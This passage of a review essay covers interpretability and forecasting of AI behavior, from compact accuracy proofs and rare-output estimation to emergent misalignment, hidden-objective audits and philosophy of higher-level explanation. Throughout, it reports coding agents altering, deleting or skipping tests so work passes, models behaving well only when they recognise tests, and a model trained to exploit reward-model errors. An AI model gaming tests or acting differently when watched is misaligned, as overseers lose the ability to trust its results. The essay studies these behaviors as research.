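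Early in training, the network answered all its training examples correctly but failed on most other pairs, because it had memorized the examples. Much later, its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply, a change called grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's error with only the key frequencies kept, and again with only those frequencies removed. Both measures changed steadily before the sharp rise, so the general algorithm was already forming while the network still failed on most new pairs. However, defining these measures required knowing the finished algorithm, so someone watching such a network train for the first time could not have used them to forecast the change.

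### Proofs about a network's accuracy

An explanation of how a network works can be convincing but only roughly right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how useful such explanations are by using them to prove a minimum accuracy. They trained 151 small one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

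The networks find the largest number by giving larger numbers more attention and copying what they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4. In the sequence 10, 20, 30, 31, for example, the 31 would get about 77% of the attention and the 30 nearly all the rest.

Each proof combines a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the weights with a mathematical argument that the true accuracy is never lower. A proof that runs the network on every sequence gives the exact accuracy, but it has to check all $64^4$, or about 17 million, sequences. Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies, most of which use their account of the network to avoid most of this work. One shows that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four. The number of cases then grows with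 the cube of the number of possible values (here 64) instead of the fourth power. Strategies that need less computation consider only pairs of numbers and assume the worst about everything else.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
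| Consider pairs of numbers | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for impossible combinations | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| A version with cruder bounds on the leftover errors | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The correction in the fourth row addresses a flaw in the simplest proofs about pairs. These proofs find the worst case by minimizing two parts of a calculation separately, which allows the same input to take different values in the two parts, even though no real sequence does this.

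Better understanding improved the trade-off between computation and accuracy. The proofs that needed the least computation assumed, as an approximation, that a number's size alone determines how much attention it gets. For the same amount of computation, these proofs tended to guarantee more for networks that fit the approximation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations of networks, because more accurate explanations give higher guarantees and simpler ones give shorter proofs. It cites further work of this kind from 2024 and 2025.

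For predicting average accuracy, though, running the network is usually better. A test on 10,000 random sequences would estimate a typical network's accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The proof about pairs guarantees only that accuracy is at least 70%, which is far below the actual figure. A compact proof is useful only to someone who needs certainty and cannot run the network on every input.

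The parts of a network that nobody understands are a key obstacle to short proofs with useful guarantees. Weights contain small irregularities that look like noise, and a short proof has to allow for them combining in the most harmful way. A sum of 100 independent errors of size 1 with random signs is usually around 10 in magnitude, but without information about the signs, a proof must allow for 100. The gap grows faster over several matrix multiplications. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated four matrices in a one-layer network, each error was small, but the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that researchers might have to replace guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

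### Estimating rare outputs

A forecaster who needs only an estimate can use far fewer runs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or hexadecimal characters. For each model and kind of input, they picked 256 tokens that were the model's top choice on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, then allowed each method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling almost never finds an input that produces the token.

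Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the alteration. If an input $x$ has probability $p(x)$ under the original distribution and $q(x)$ under the altered one, then

$$\Pr(\text{output } t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if that output is $t$ and 0 if it isn't. For example, an input that is 10,000 times as common in the altered distribution counts as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence. Wu and Hilton chose the altered distributions with the help of gradients, which measure how much each part of the input raises the score of the target token. Computing gradients requires the weights but no understanding of them.

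Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to numbers inside the network and uses it to estimate how often the network would produce the target token. The best version splits the network's final internal state into two parts and assumes that they vary independently. Combining every first part with every second part turns $n$ observed states into $n^2$ artificial ones, so 65,536 observations yield about 4.3 billion.

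Both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best, which suggests that searching for triggering inputs was more useful than modeling the internals statistically. But the ranking depends on the scoring method. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted all estimates, because their score is undefined at zero. They used a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real forecaster would not know.

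Parulekar and Liu compared the methods without this adjustment and added a new one that uses the network's internal states. It estimates the chance of reaching each of a series of increasingly high scores for the target token, given that the previous one was reached, and multiplies the results. A probability of one in 100 million could be split into eight steps, each with a chance of one in ten. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. Methods that use the internals can therefore beat a search for inputs even on this benchmark, though only for small models and single tokens.

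A statistical argument can sometimes estimate the probability of an output even when searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given string, so importance sampling would estimate the string's probability as zero. But someone who knows that the model computes this function can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of any given string as $2^{-256}$.

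### Whole responses and agent runs

Developers usually worry about whole responses or actions. Angell and colleagues estimated how often models respond harmfully to a given request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models with safety training and had another model judge the responses. In one test each model always chose the most probable token, and in another they randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request from each model.

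| Model | Requests with a harmful response, most probable tokens | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from errors by the judge. If it mislabeled one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. But the figure for Olmo-3-7B implies that the judge wrongly flags at most about one in 50,000 of that model's responses. Unless the judge makes many more mistakes on other models' responses, most of the increase is real.

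To estimate these probabilities with fewer runs, the researchers used a small piece of knowledge about the network's internals. They compared its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and took the average difference as a direction. Adding this direction to the activity while the network runs, which is called steering, makes harmful responses more common. They sampled from the steered model and weighted each harmful response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the steered model. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

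The steered model has to be harmful in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which alters the weights instead of steering, explains why. If a kind of response accounts for much of the original model's harmful output but the altered model rarely produces it, most samples miss it and the estimate is too low. When such a response does appear, its correction factor is so large that it can dominate the estimate.

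The same method could in principle estimate how often an agent alters a test. In the formula for the probability of a trajectory $\tau$, the environment factors are the same for the original and the steered agent, so they cancel:

$$\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)} = \prod_k \frac{P_{\text{net}}(G_k \mid C_k)}{Q_{\text{net}}(G_k \mid C_k)}$$

Here $Q$ stands for the steered agent's probabilities. A forecaster would not need to know the environment's probabilities, but would still have to run the steered agent in that environment. This approach works poorly for long runs. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The logarithm of the ratio for the whole run then has a standard deviation of 1 after 100 tokens and 10 after 10,000. At 10,000 tokens, correction factors commonly differ by a factor of more than 20,000, so a few runs determine the whole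 estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by steering only the first part of a response, which would help with an agent only if early steps determine whether it alters the test.

A forecaster can also extrapolate from ordinary samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) measures the probability that each query in a test set produces some behavior, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest in a much larger set. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000, and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behavior once in 1,000 attempts. This method requires no knowledge of the network's algorithms, but it assumes that real queries resemble the test queries. That assumption can fail easily, since Angell and colleagues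 found that just rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

### Estimates without any runs

The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes to estimate a network's average behavior from its structure alone. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the center, illustrates the potential gain with a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions all hold. If each has a one-in-a-million probability and researchers can tell from the network's structure that they are independent, they can multiply the probabilities to get $10^{-18}$. Estimating this by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take a few million.

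The low probability in this example depends on the three conditions being independent. If they have a common cause and always occur together, the probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. The conditions that lead an agent to alter tests are often connected. For instance, a misleading specification makes failed repairs more likely and also makes the test look wrong. Researchers would therefore have to understand the structure well enough to know which conditions are independent.

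The center conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that would let a program match the accuracy of sampling in the same time. The program would deduce its estimate instead of generalizing from examples. If it had no explanation and saw 100 inputs that all gave the output 1, it would not assume anything about other inputs. For structured networks, such as trained ones, the center expects deduction to do much better than sampling. However, the explanation might be as incomprehensible to humans as the weights, so success would not by itself give people a mechanistic account they can use.

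The center also expects that a program could find the explanation in about the time it takes to train the network. Even if this is right, sampling would often take less computation. Suppose training takes $10^{26}$ operations. By the earlier arithmetic, ruling out a one-in-a-million behavior takes $6 \times 10^{22}$, less than a thousandth as many. For a behavior with a probability of one in 10 billion, sampling would take $6 \times 10^{26}$ operations, more than finding the explanation. The explanation would also save computation if developers used it to answer thousands of different questions.

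So far the center has shown a clear gain over sampling for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers simple networks with random weights, in which layers of multiplications and additions alternate with a fixed function. One such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0. If its input follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives an average output of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.399. Averaging over 10,000 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.006, so the formula is quicker and more accurate here.

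The researchers extended this idea to whole networks. They started with the distribution of the inputs and calculated how each layer changes it, tracking averages and how pairs of quantities vary together. The more precise versions also tracked departures from a bell curve. In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers (layers between input and output), the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, the most precise version did worse than sampling. The researchers proved that for any fixed number of layers, the method outperforms sampling if the network is wide enough.

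The method's advantage over sampling was largest for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with that many runs would usually not observe such an event.

Language models have trained weights, attention and many more layers, and their inputs do not follow a simple formula. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, with trained networks still to be handled. Wu and colleagues think this will probably require following how structure develops during training. The result shows that calculation can predict the behavior of some neural networks better than running them, but it gives no evidence yet that this is true of language models.

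### Models that recognize tests

If an agent behaved well only when it recognized a test, even unlimited test runs would wrongly predict its behavior outside tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported signs that this could become a problem. After further training, the share of test runs in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

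How much this matters depends on how the model behaves when it does not notice. Suppose it recognizes a share $r$ of tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves at a rate $q_u$ in the others. Developers will then measure a rate of

$$q_{\text{test}} = (1 - r)\,q_u$$

If $r$ is 20.6%, the rate in unrecognized situations is 1.26 times the measured rate, a modest error. If $r$ is 99%, it is 100 times the measured rate, and if the model recognizes every test, 3 million clean runs provide no evidence about real use. Additional runs make the measured rate more precise but don't correct this error. The true $r$ could be higher than the written reasoning suggests, because a model may react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

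Researchers can get around this problem if they can find the internal activity that represents being in a test, suppress it, and run the model again. Anthropic did this in its 2025 safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, which suggests that its good behavior there depended partly on recognizing them. Ordinary runs could not have provided this evidence, but it is indirect. Suppressing one kind of activity can disturb others, and researchers may not have found every representation of being tested.

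Wu and Hilton suggest using estimates of rare outputs for the same purpose. Developers could define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some small probability to anything the model might meet in real use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action over that distribution. A model that behaves well in recognizable tests but badly elsewhere would have a small but detectable probability of catastrophe, provided the estimation method works without an example of the triggering input. Importance sampling needs such an example, which is one reason the Alignment Research Center continues to pursue methods that don't.

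### How much researchers can explain

Existing methods explain only parts of what a large language model does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which show which internal features influenced one another and led to a particular token for a given prompt. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, as their account predicted.

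Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the mechanism. Each graph covers one token, so explaining every token in an agent's run of 100,000 tokens would take 100,000 graphs. A researcher might need to study only the tokens that determine an action, but would first have to find them. A graph of a finished step also explains only that step and doesn't predict the next one.

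Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They hope this understanding will help detect failures that behavioral tests miss, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, but consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough. They list when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems.

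*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports a more encouraging result for coarse predictions. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's responses during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data discovered the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams combined several methods, including searching the network's features, searching the training data and talking with the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the network's internals contributed, or whether the fourth team would have succeeded if given the training data but not the weights.

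## Does agent behavior need explaining at its own level?

A perfect simulation of an agent predicts what it will do without explaining it. Someone who runs an exact copy of the coding agent can find out that it will alter the test at its fortieth tool call. They can also change the prompt or a file and run the copy again to see what the agent would have done under those conditions. But each run covers only one set of conditions, and after a thousand runs the person still has to work out what the runs with altered tests have in common. Many philosophers hold that descriptions of the smallest parts are often useless for this. For an agent, the alternative would be to describe its goals, plans and beliefs.

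### Pegs, money and molecules

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known example in 1975. A rigid board has a square hole one inch wide and a round hole one inch across. A cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch wide, passes through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches. In principle, a physicist could calculate every possible path of every particle in the peg and find that none takes it through the round hole. Putnam thought this calculation would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it buries the relevant facts (the sizes, the shapes and the rigidity) among countless irrelevant ones.

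The philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1999 that the calculation explains the result perfectly well, only in more detail than Putnam wanted. If so, whether to prefer the geometry depends on what the person asking wants to know. For prediction, though, the geometry has an advantage regardless of taste, because it applies to the next peg, whether steel, wood or ice, without a new calculation.

Jerry Fodor made a similar argument about whole sciences in 1974. Under Gresham's law, bad money drives out good when both have the same legal value. Money can be coins, shells, banknotes or entries in a bank's records, so translating the law into physics would require a list of all these things, joined by "or". The items have nothing physical in common, so the list wouldn't help anyone predict the next kind of money that people invent. Similarly, an agent can tamper with a test by overwriting the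 expected value, deleting the test, or changing a settings file so that the test never runs. These actions share few tokens, but any programmer would recognize them as the same kind of action.

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them. A pyramid-shaped ammonia molecule turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so it favors neither orientation, as one would expect from symmetrical laws. A sugar molecule is too large to do this and stays left-handed or right-handed. The laws allow both forms, and a particular molecule's form depends on its history, which is external to the laws. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell take Anderson's "different" to mean new large-scale variables and rules that make most of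 the small-scale detail unnecessary for prediction.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett imagines a huge pattern in the Game of Life that works as a computer and plays chess. An observer can predict its next move by updating every cell, or by treating it as a player that wants to win and working out which move is best. The second method, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is occasionally wrong but takes vastly less work. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more compact than a list of every element, and observers may reasonably accept different numbers of errors for a more compact description. Berenstain's similar criterion had the problem that a rule and a starting state always provide a short description of the result, however random it looks. The chess example avoids this problem because the intentional stance also saves most of the computation.

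### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument challenges ordinary higher-level causes as well as strongly emergent ones. Suppose we say that an agent altered a test because it had the goal of making the test pass. The goal supervenes on the agent's detailed state, which includes every number the network has computed. That state, together with the program's rules, is already sufficient for the next action. The goal therefore seems to cause nothing, unless the action has two separate sufficient causes, as when two bullets hit a man at the same moment and either would have killed him. Kim thought it implausible that every action has two such causes. He concluded that a higher-level property must either be identical with something at the lower level or cause nothing. His premise that the lower level is complete is open to dispute for brains but hard to deny for a network, because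 its outputs follow from arithmetic.

A common reply is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include what made the difference and leave out the rest. Stephen Yablo illustrated this in 1992 with a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet patch. The scarlet color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would also have pecked at crimson, so it is better to say that it pecked because the patch was red.

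List (2025) turns this idea into two conditions in *Can AI systems have free will?* A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if the person would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. The agent's exact microstate fails the first condition. If one rounding error had been different, the agent would have been in a different microstate, but in most cases the agent would still have altered the test. A goal could satisfy both conditions.

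A follower of Kim can answer that this only identifies the most informative thing to mention, while the microstate still produces the action. That may be right as metaphysics, but a forecaster needs to know what makes the difference to the action. Kim also left room for goals, because he accepted that a property defined by its causal role can be identified with whatever fills that role. On this view, an agent's goal would be whichever internal state fills the causal role of a goal, and researchers could look for it.

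List's conditions also allow that no goal explains an agent's action. If rewording a file's comments would have led the agent to repair the function instead, its goal of passing the test did not make the difference by itself. The proportional cause might then be the goal together with the wording of the comments, or a habit much narrower than a goal.

### Higher-level explanation in AI

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply the case for higher-level explanation to neural networks. They argue that scientists study complex systems from the top down. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a person's behavior neuron by neuron. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out nearly everything,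 including unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to disappointing results. In 2021, for example, researchers reported that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences. As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to change a model's behavior.

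Their argument about size is weaker than it looks. Putnam's peg contains around $10^{24}$ atoms, yet a sentence of geometry explains why it doesn't fit the round hole, because an explanation only has to cover the behavior in question. The objection about unusual cases applies to any short description, including a top-down one. An account of an agent's goals would also leave out the odd comment in a file. Representation engineering involves reading and changing numbers inside the network, so the disagreement is mainly about which internal units to study.

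Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, makes the stronger claim that nobody can deduce some of a neural network's abilities from the behavior of its individual neurons, even in principle. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but the ability to recognize a cat in a new picture belongs to the whole network. He compares this to thermodynamics, whose laws physicists discovered before they had a theory of molecules. Philosophers still debate whether those laws can be fully derived from the molecular theory.

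Whether Havlík is right depends on whether "the behavior of individual neurons" includes the connections between them. If it doesn't, nobody can deduce the network's abilities from it, but no reductionist claims otherwise. If the connections are included, anyone can deduce the network's output for any input by carrying out the forward pass. Havlík might still argue that a detailed account of the parts cannot explain a general ability. One of his main examples is grokking, the sudden improvement on new cases late in training. But Nanda and colleagues explained an instance of grokking with such an account, showing how a small network uses rotations to add.

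Havlík also cites a finding that changing one weight by about $10^{-10}$ before training can affect the finished network as much as starting again with new random weights. This sensitivity makes the result of training hard to predict, but it doesn't make a finished network hard to predict for someone who has its weights.

Krakauer and colleagues want researchers to use the word "emergence" more sparingly. In work on language models, it often means that an ability appears suddenly as models get larger. They cite a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Such jumps can result from how researchers score answers. If every answer had four digits and a model got each digit right independently, these scores would correspond to 32%, 53% and 95% of digits correct, a much steadier rise.

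Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word for cases where a network forms new coarse-grained variables that "screen off" the details beneath them. In terms of probability, a coarse variable $V$ screens off the microstate $x$ from future behavior $Y$ if

$$\Pr(Y \mid V, x) = \Pr(Y \mid V)$$

so that someone who knows $V$ gains nothing for predicting $Y$ by also learning $x$. They add that $V$ should provide a shorter description, which rules out taking $V$ to be the microstate itself.

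One candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. The legal moves in Othello depend only on the position of the pieces and whose turn it is. If the network used such a representation, an observer could predict from these two facts alone which moves it would treat as legal. But Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network uses one, and they cite another study that describes the supposed board model as a large "bag of heuristics". They conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is so far incomplete. They are more confident about human psychology, where we can often predict what people do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, without knowing anything about their neurons.

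### What mechanistic researchers look for

Supporters of mechanistic interpretability reply that they are already looking for higher-level structure. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that researchers study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by finding out what the important components do and how they work together. They borrow Dennett's idea of patterns and say that an explanation doesn't have to go down to the level of single weights.

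Their main example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit, or group of connected neurons, in it that detects curves. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 weights, but a few English sentences can describe its algorithm. Early neurons detect small edges, later ones combine these into lines, and the last ones combine lines into curves. To test this description, one of the researchers used it to set the weights of a new circuit by hand. The new circuit's responses closely resembled those of the original. Anderson considered this kind of reconstruction impossible for the world as a whole, and the researchers could do it in this small case only after they had found the higher-level description.

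Kästner and Crook also give an example about prediction. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers discovered that some of CLIP's neurons respond both to a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows this can expect the same mistake with other objects and labels. Kästner and Crook acknowledge that such knowledge will not let people precisely predict a system's effects in real social settings. For example, someone who knows about the neurons still can't tell from them who will put labels on things.

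In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also reject the sharp contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behavior. Researchers learn what needs explaining by observing behavior, and unusual errors can help them decide between possible algorithms. To find out what an internal component does, they often change it and observe how the output changes. Williams and colleagues therefore dismiss Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge of reductionism. Mechanisms exist at many levels, and a researcher can study a high-level mechanism without treating its parts as more real.

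They also doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. When researchers allow more features in their analysis, one broad feature may split into several narrow ones, and no general principle determines which version is right. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing whichever division best serves the purpose at hand. A feature is typically a direction in the activity of many neurons. Many different network states share the same value of a feature, so it is already a coarse description, like the projections that simplify some cellular automata. Even if no division is the true one, researchers can measure which works best for forecasting behavior in altered tests.

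### A persona inside the network

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that OpenAI's model GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means roughly "unexpected". Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for an internal explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained each of several copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of wrong advice about one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, then asked it 44 questions that might bring out harmful answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

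Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity at one layer as a sum of features, most of which are zero at any time. If $h$ is the list of numbers at that layer for one token, then

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

up to a constant, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ its strength. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. The researchers ranked them by how much their average strength rose after training on wrong advice and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original model with each one by adding a multiple of $d_i$ to $h$. Finally, they selected the ten features that caused the most harmful answers while making no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

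The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made such answers less common. The rise in this one feature also separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. This test was not entirely independent, because they had used nine misaligned models to rank the features.

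The feature also responded to smaller amounts of bad data than the behavioral test did. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already substantially stronger, but the rate of malicious answers was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. A separate model was trained at each percentage, so the feature indicated what more bad data would do, but did not show that the model trained on 5% bad data would misbehave later.

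*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the approach on four open-weight models. Of the 126 features chosen because their descriptions suggested a connection with misbehavior, such as manipulation or sarcasm, about a fifth caused misaligned answers when steered.

| Model | Highest misalignment after training on bad advice | Highest misalignment from steering one feature |
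|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.7% | 16.3% |

In the three smaller models, the researchers also steered features picked at random from those that had changed most during training. This produced an average misalignment rate of at most 0.2%, compared with 2% to 5% for the features they had chosen by description. Describing features in terms of characters and manner therefore helped the researchers find the causes of misalignment. The size of a feature's change was unrelated to how much misalignment the feature caused when steered, so it did not help them find the causes.

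These results support reductionism in one respect. An internal variable helps explain why training on wrong advice about cars can lead to suggestions to rob a bank, and changing the variable changes the behavior. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from its original training text, and that strengthening a malicious one is an easy way to make bad advice more likely. This explains the behavior of the whole network in terms of one of its parts. It is also a counterexample to AI Frontiers' claim, published a month earlier, that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent".

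The critics can point out that the explanation never mentions an individual weight, and that its central term, a toxic persona, comes from describing people. Williams and colleagues distinguish the part of a network that carries information from what the information is about. Here a direction in one layer carries the information, which is about a type of character. Researchers needed the direction to steer the model and the description to understand why the direction had such broad effects. The study therefore supports both sides, as long as the reductionist accepts parts larger than individual weights and the critic accepts that such parts can lie inside the network.

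The toxic persona does not screen off the rest of the network. It increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, which a sarcasm feature did increase. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice also misbehaved differently, and no model's behavior matched the effect of any single feature. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated three of the harmful features. Training models on these human-written texts made many answers incoherent, but never more than 4.6% misaligned. Training them on questions and answers with similar content, written by another model, produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers and few incoherent ones. Knowing what a feature responds to was therefore not enough to predict which training data would cause misbehavior.

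### Goals and plans in a coding agent

The persona studies mostly measured answers to single questions, whereas a coding agent acts over many steps. A programmer who says the agent "wanted the test to pass" is taking Dennett's intentional stance. List wants capacities such as agency to be more than an observer's interpretation, and he treats the success of this stance as evidence that a system really is an agent. He adds that a low-level description can also be correct, and that an agent can choose freely and still be predictable. For example, his friends know his preferences, so they can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink.

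List would not attribute choice to a system unless doing so explains it clearly better than the alternatives. He thinks a chess computer fails this test, because we can describe it as a function that assigns a next position to each position. The example is less convincing than he suggests, because a table of that function would have more than $10^{40}$ entries, and the obvious way to shorten it is to mention what the program maximizes. List concedes in a footnote that someone who has to mention this may not have eliminated the language of choice.

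A rival description of the coding agent, without goals, might be that it changes the expected value whenever three repairs have failed and the test file is writable. The two descriptions make different predictions if the file is write-protected. An agent that follows the rule will leave the test alone, while one with the goal of making the test pass should look for another way, such as changing the settings to skip the test or writing a function that returns the expected value only for the tested input.

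If an agent has a real goal, knowing it should also help someone predict the agent's behavior in many situations after observing only a few. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the file is writable or the prompt is strict, can combine in 1,024 ways. Measuring how often the agent alters tests, with 100 runs per combination, would take 102,400 runs. If someone could try 50 combinations, attribute a goal to the agent, and correctly predict most of the other rates, "goal" would name a real pattern in Dennett's sense. If the attributed goal did not help predict the other rates, the forecaster would have to measure every combination.

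The existing evidence counts against a simple, fixed goal. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 cheated on most of one set of problems under a loose prompt but on almost none under a strict one. A fixed goal of passing tests doesn't fit its behavior under the strict prompt. A fixed goal of following instructions doesn't fit either, because every pass under the loose prompt broke the instructions. One can still say that the strict prompt gave the agent a different goal, but then the goal belongs to the agent under a particular prompt, not to the network alone. Anyone who attributes such a goal has to do so before seeing the result, because some goal will always fit afterwards.

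Evidence from inside the network could help distinguish a goal from a set of habits. If researchers found a feature that seemed to represent the goal of passing tests, weakening it should make the agent edit tests, delete tests and change settings less often. If only the edits became less frequent, the feature would represent something narrower. Wang and colleagues report one result that suggests a broader trait. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions, but its toxic persona feature was more active and it deceived people more often in other tests.

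Plans are easier to test when the agent writes them down. Suppose an agent writes in its notes that it will repair the function and then run the test. A researcher can pause the run, change the written plan to updating the expected value, and let the agent continue. If the agent's actions follow the new text across many trials, the written plan is a difference-making cause in List's sense. If the agent repairs the function anyway, the notes did not control what it did. The results for goals and plans could differ, because an agent might carry out whatever plan is in its notes and still show no stable goal from one prompt to the next.
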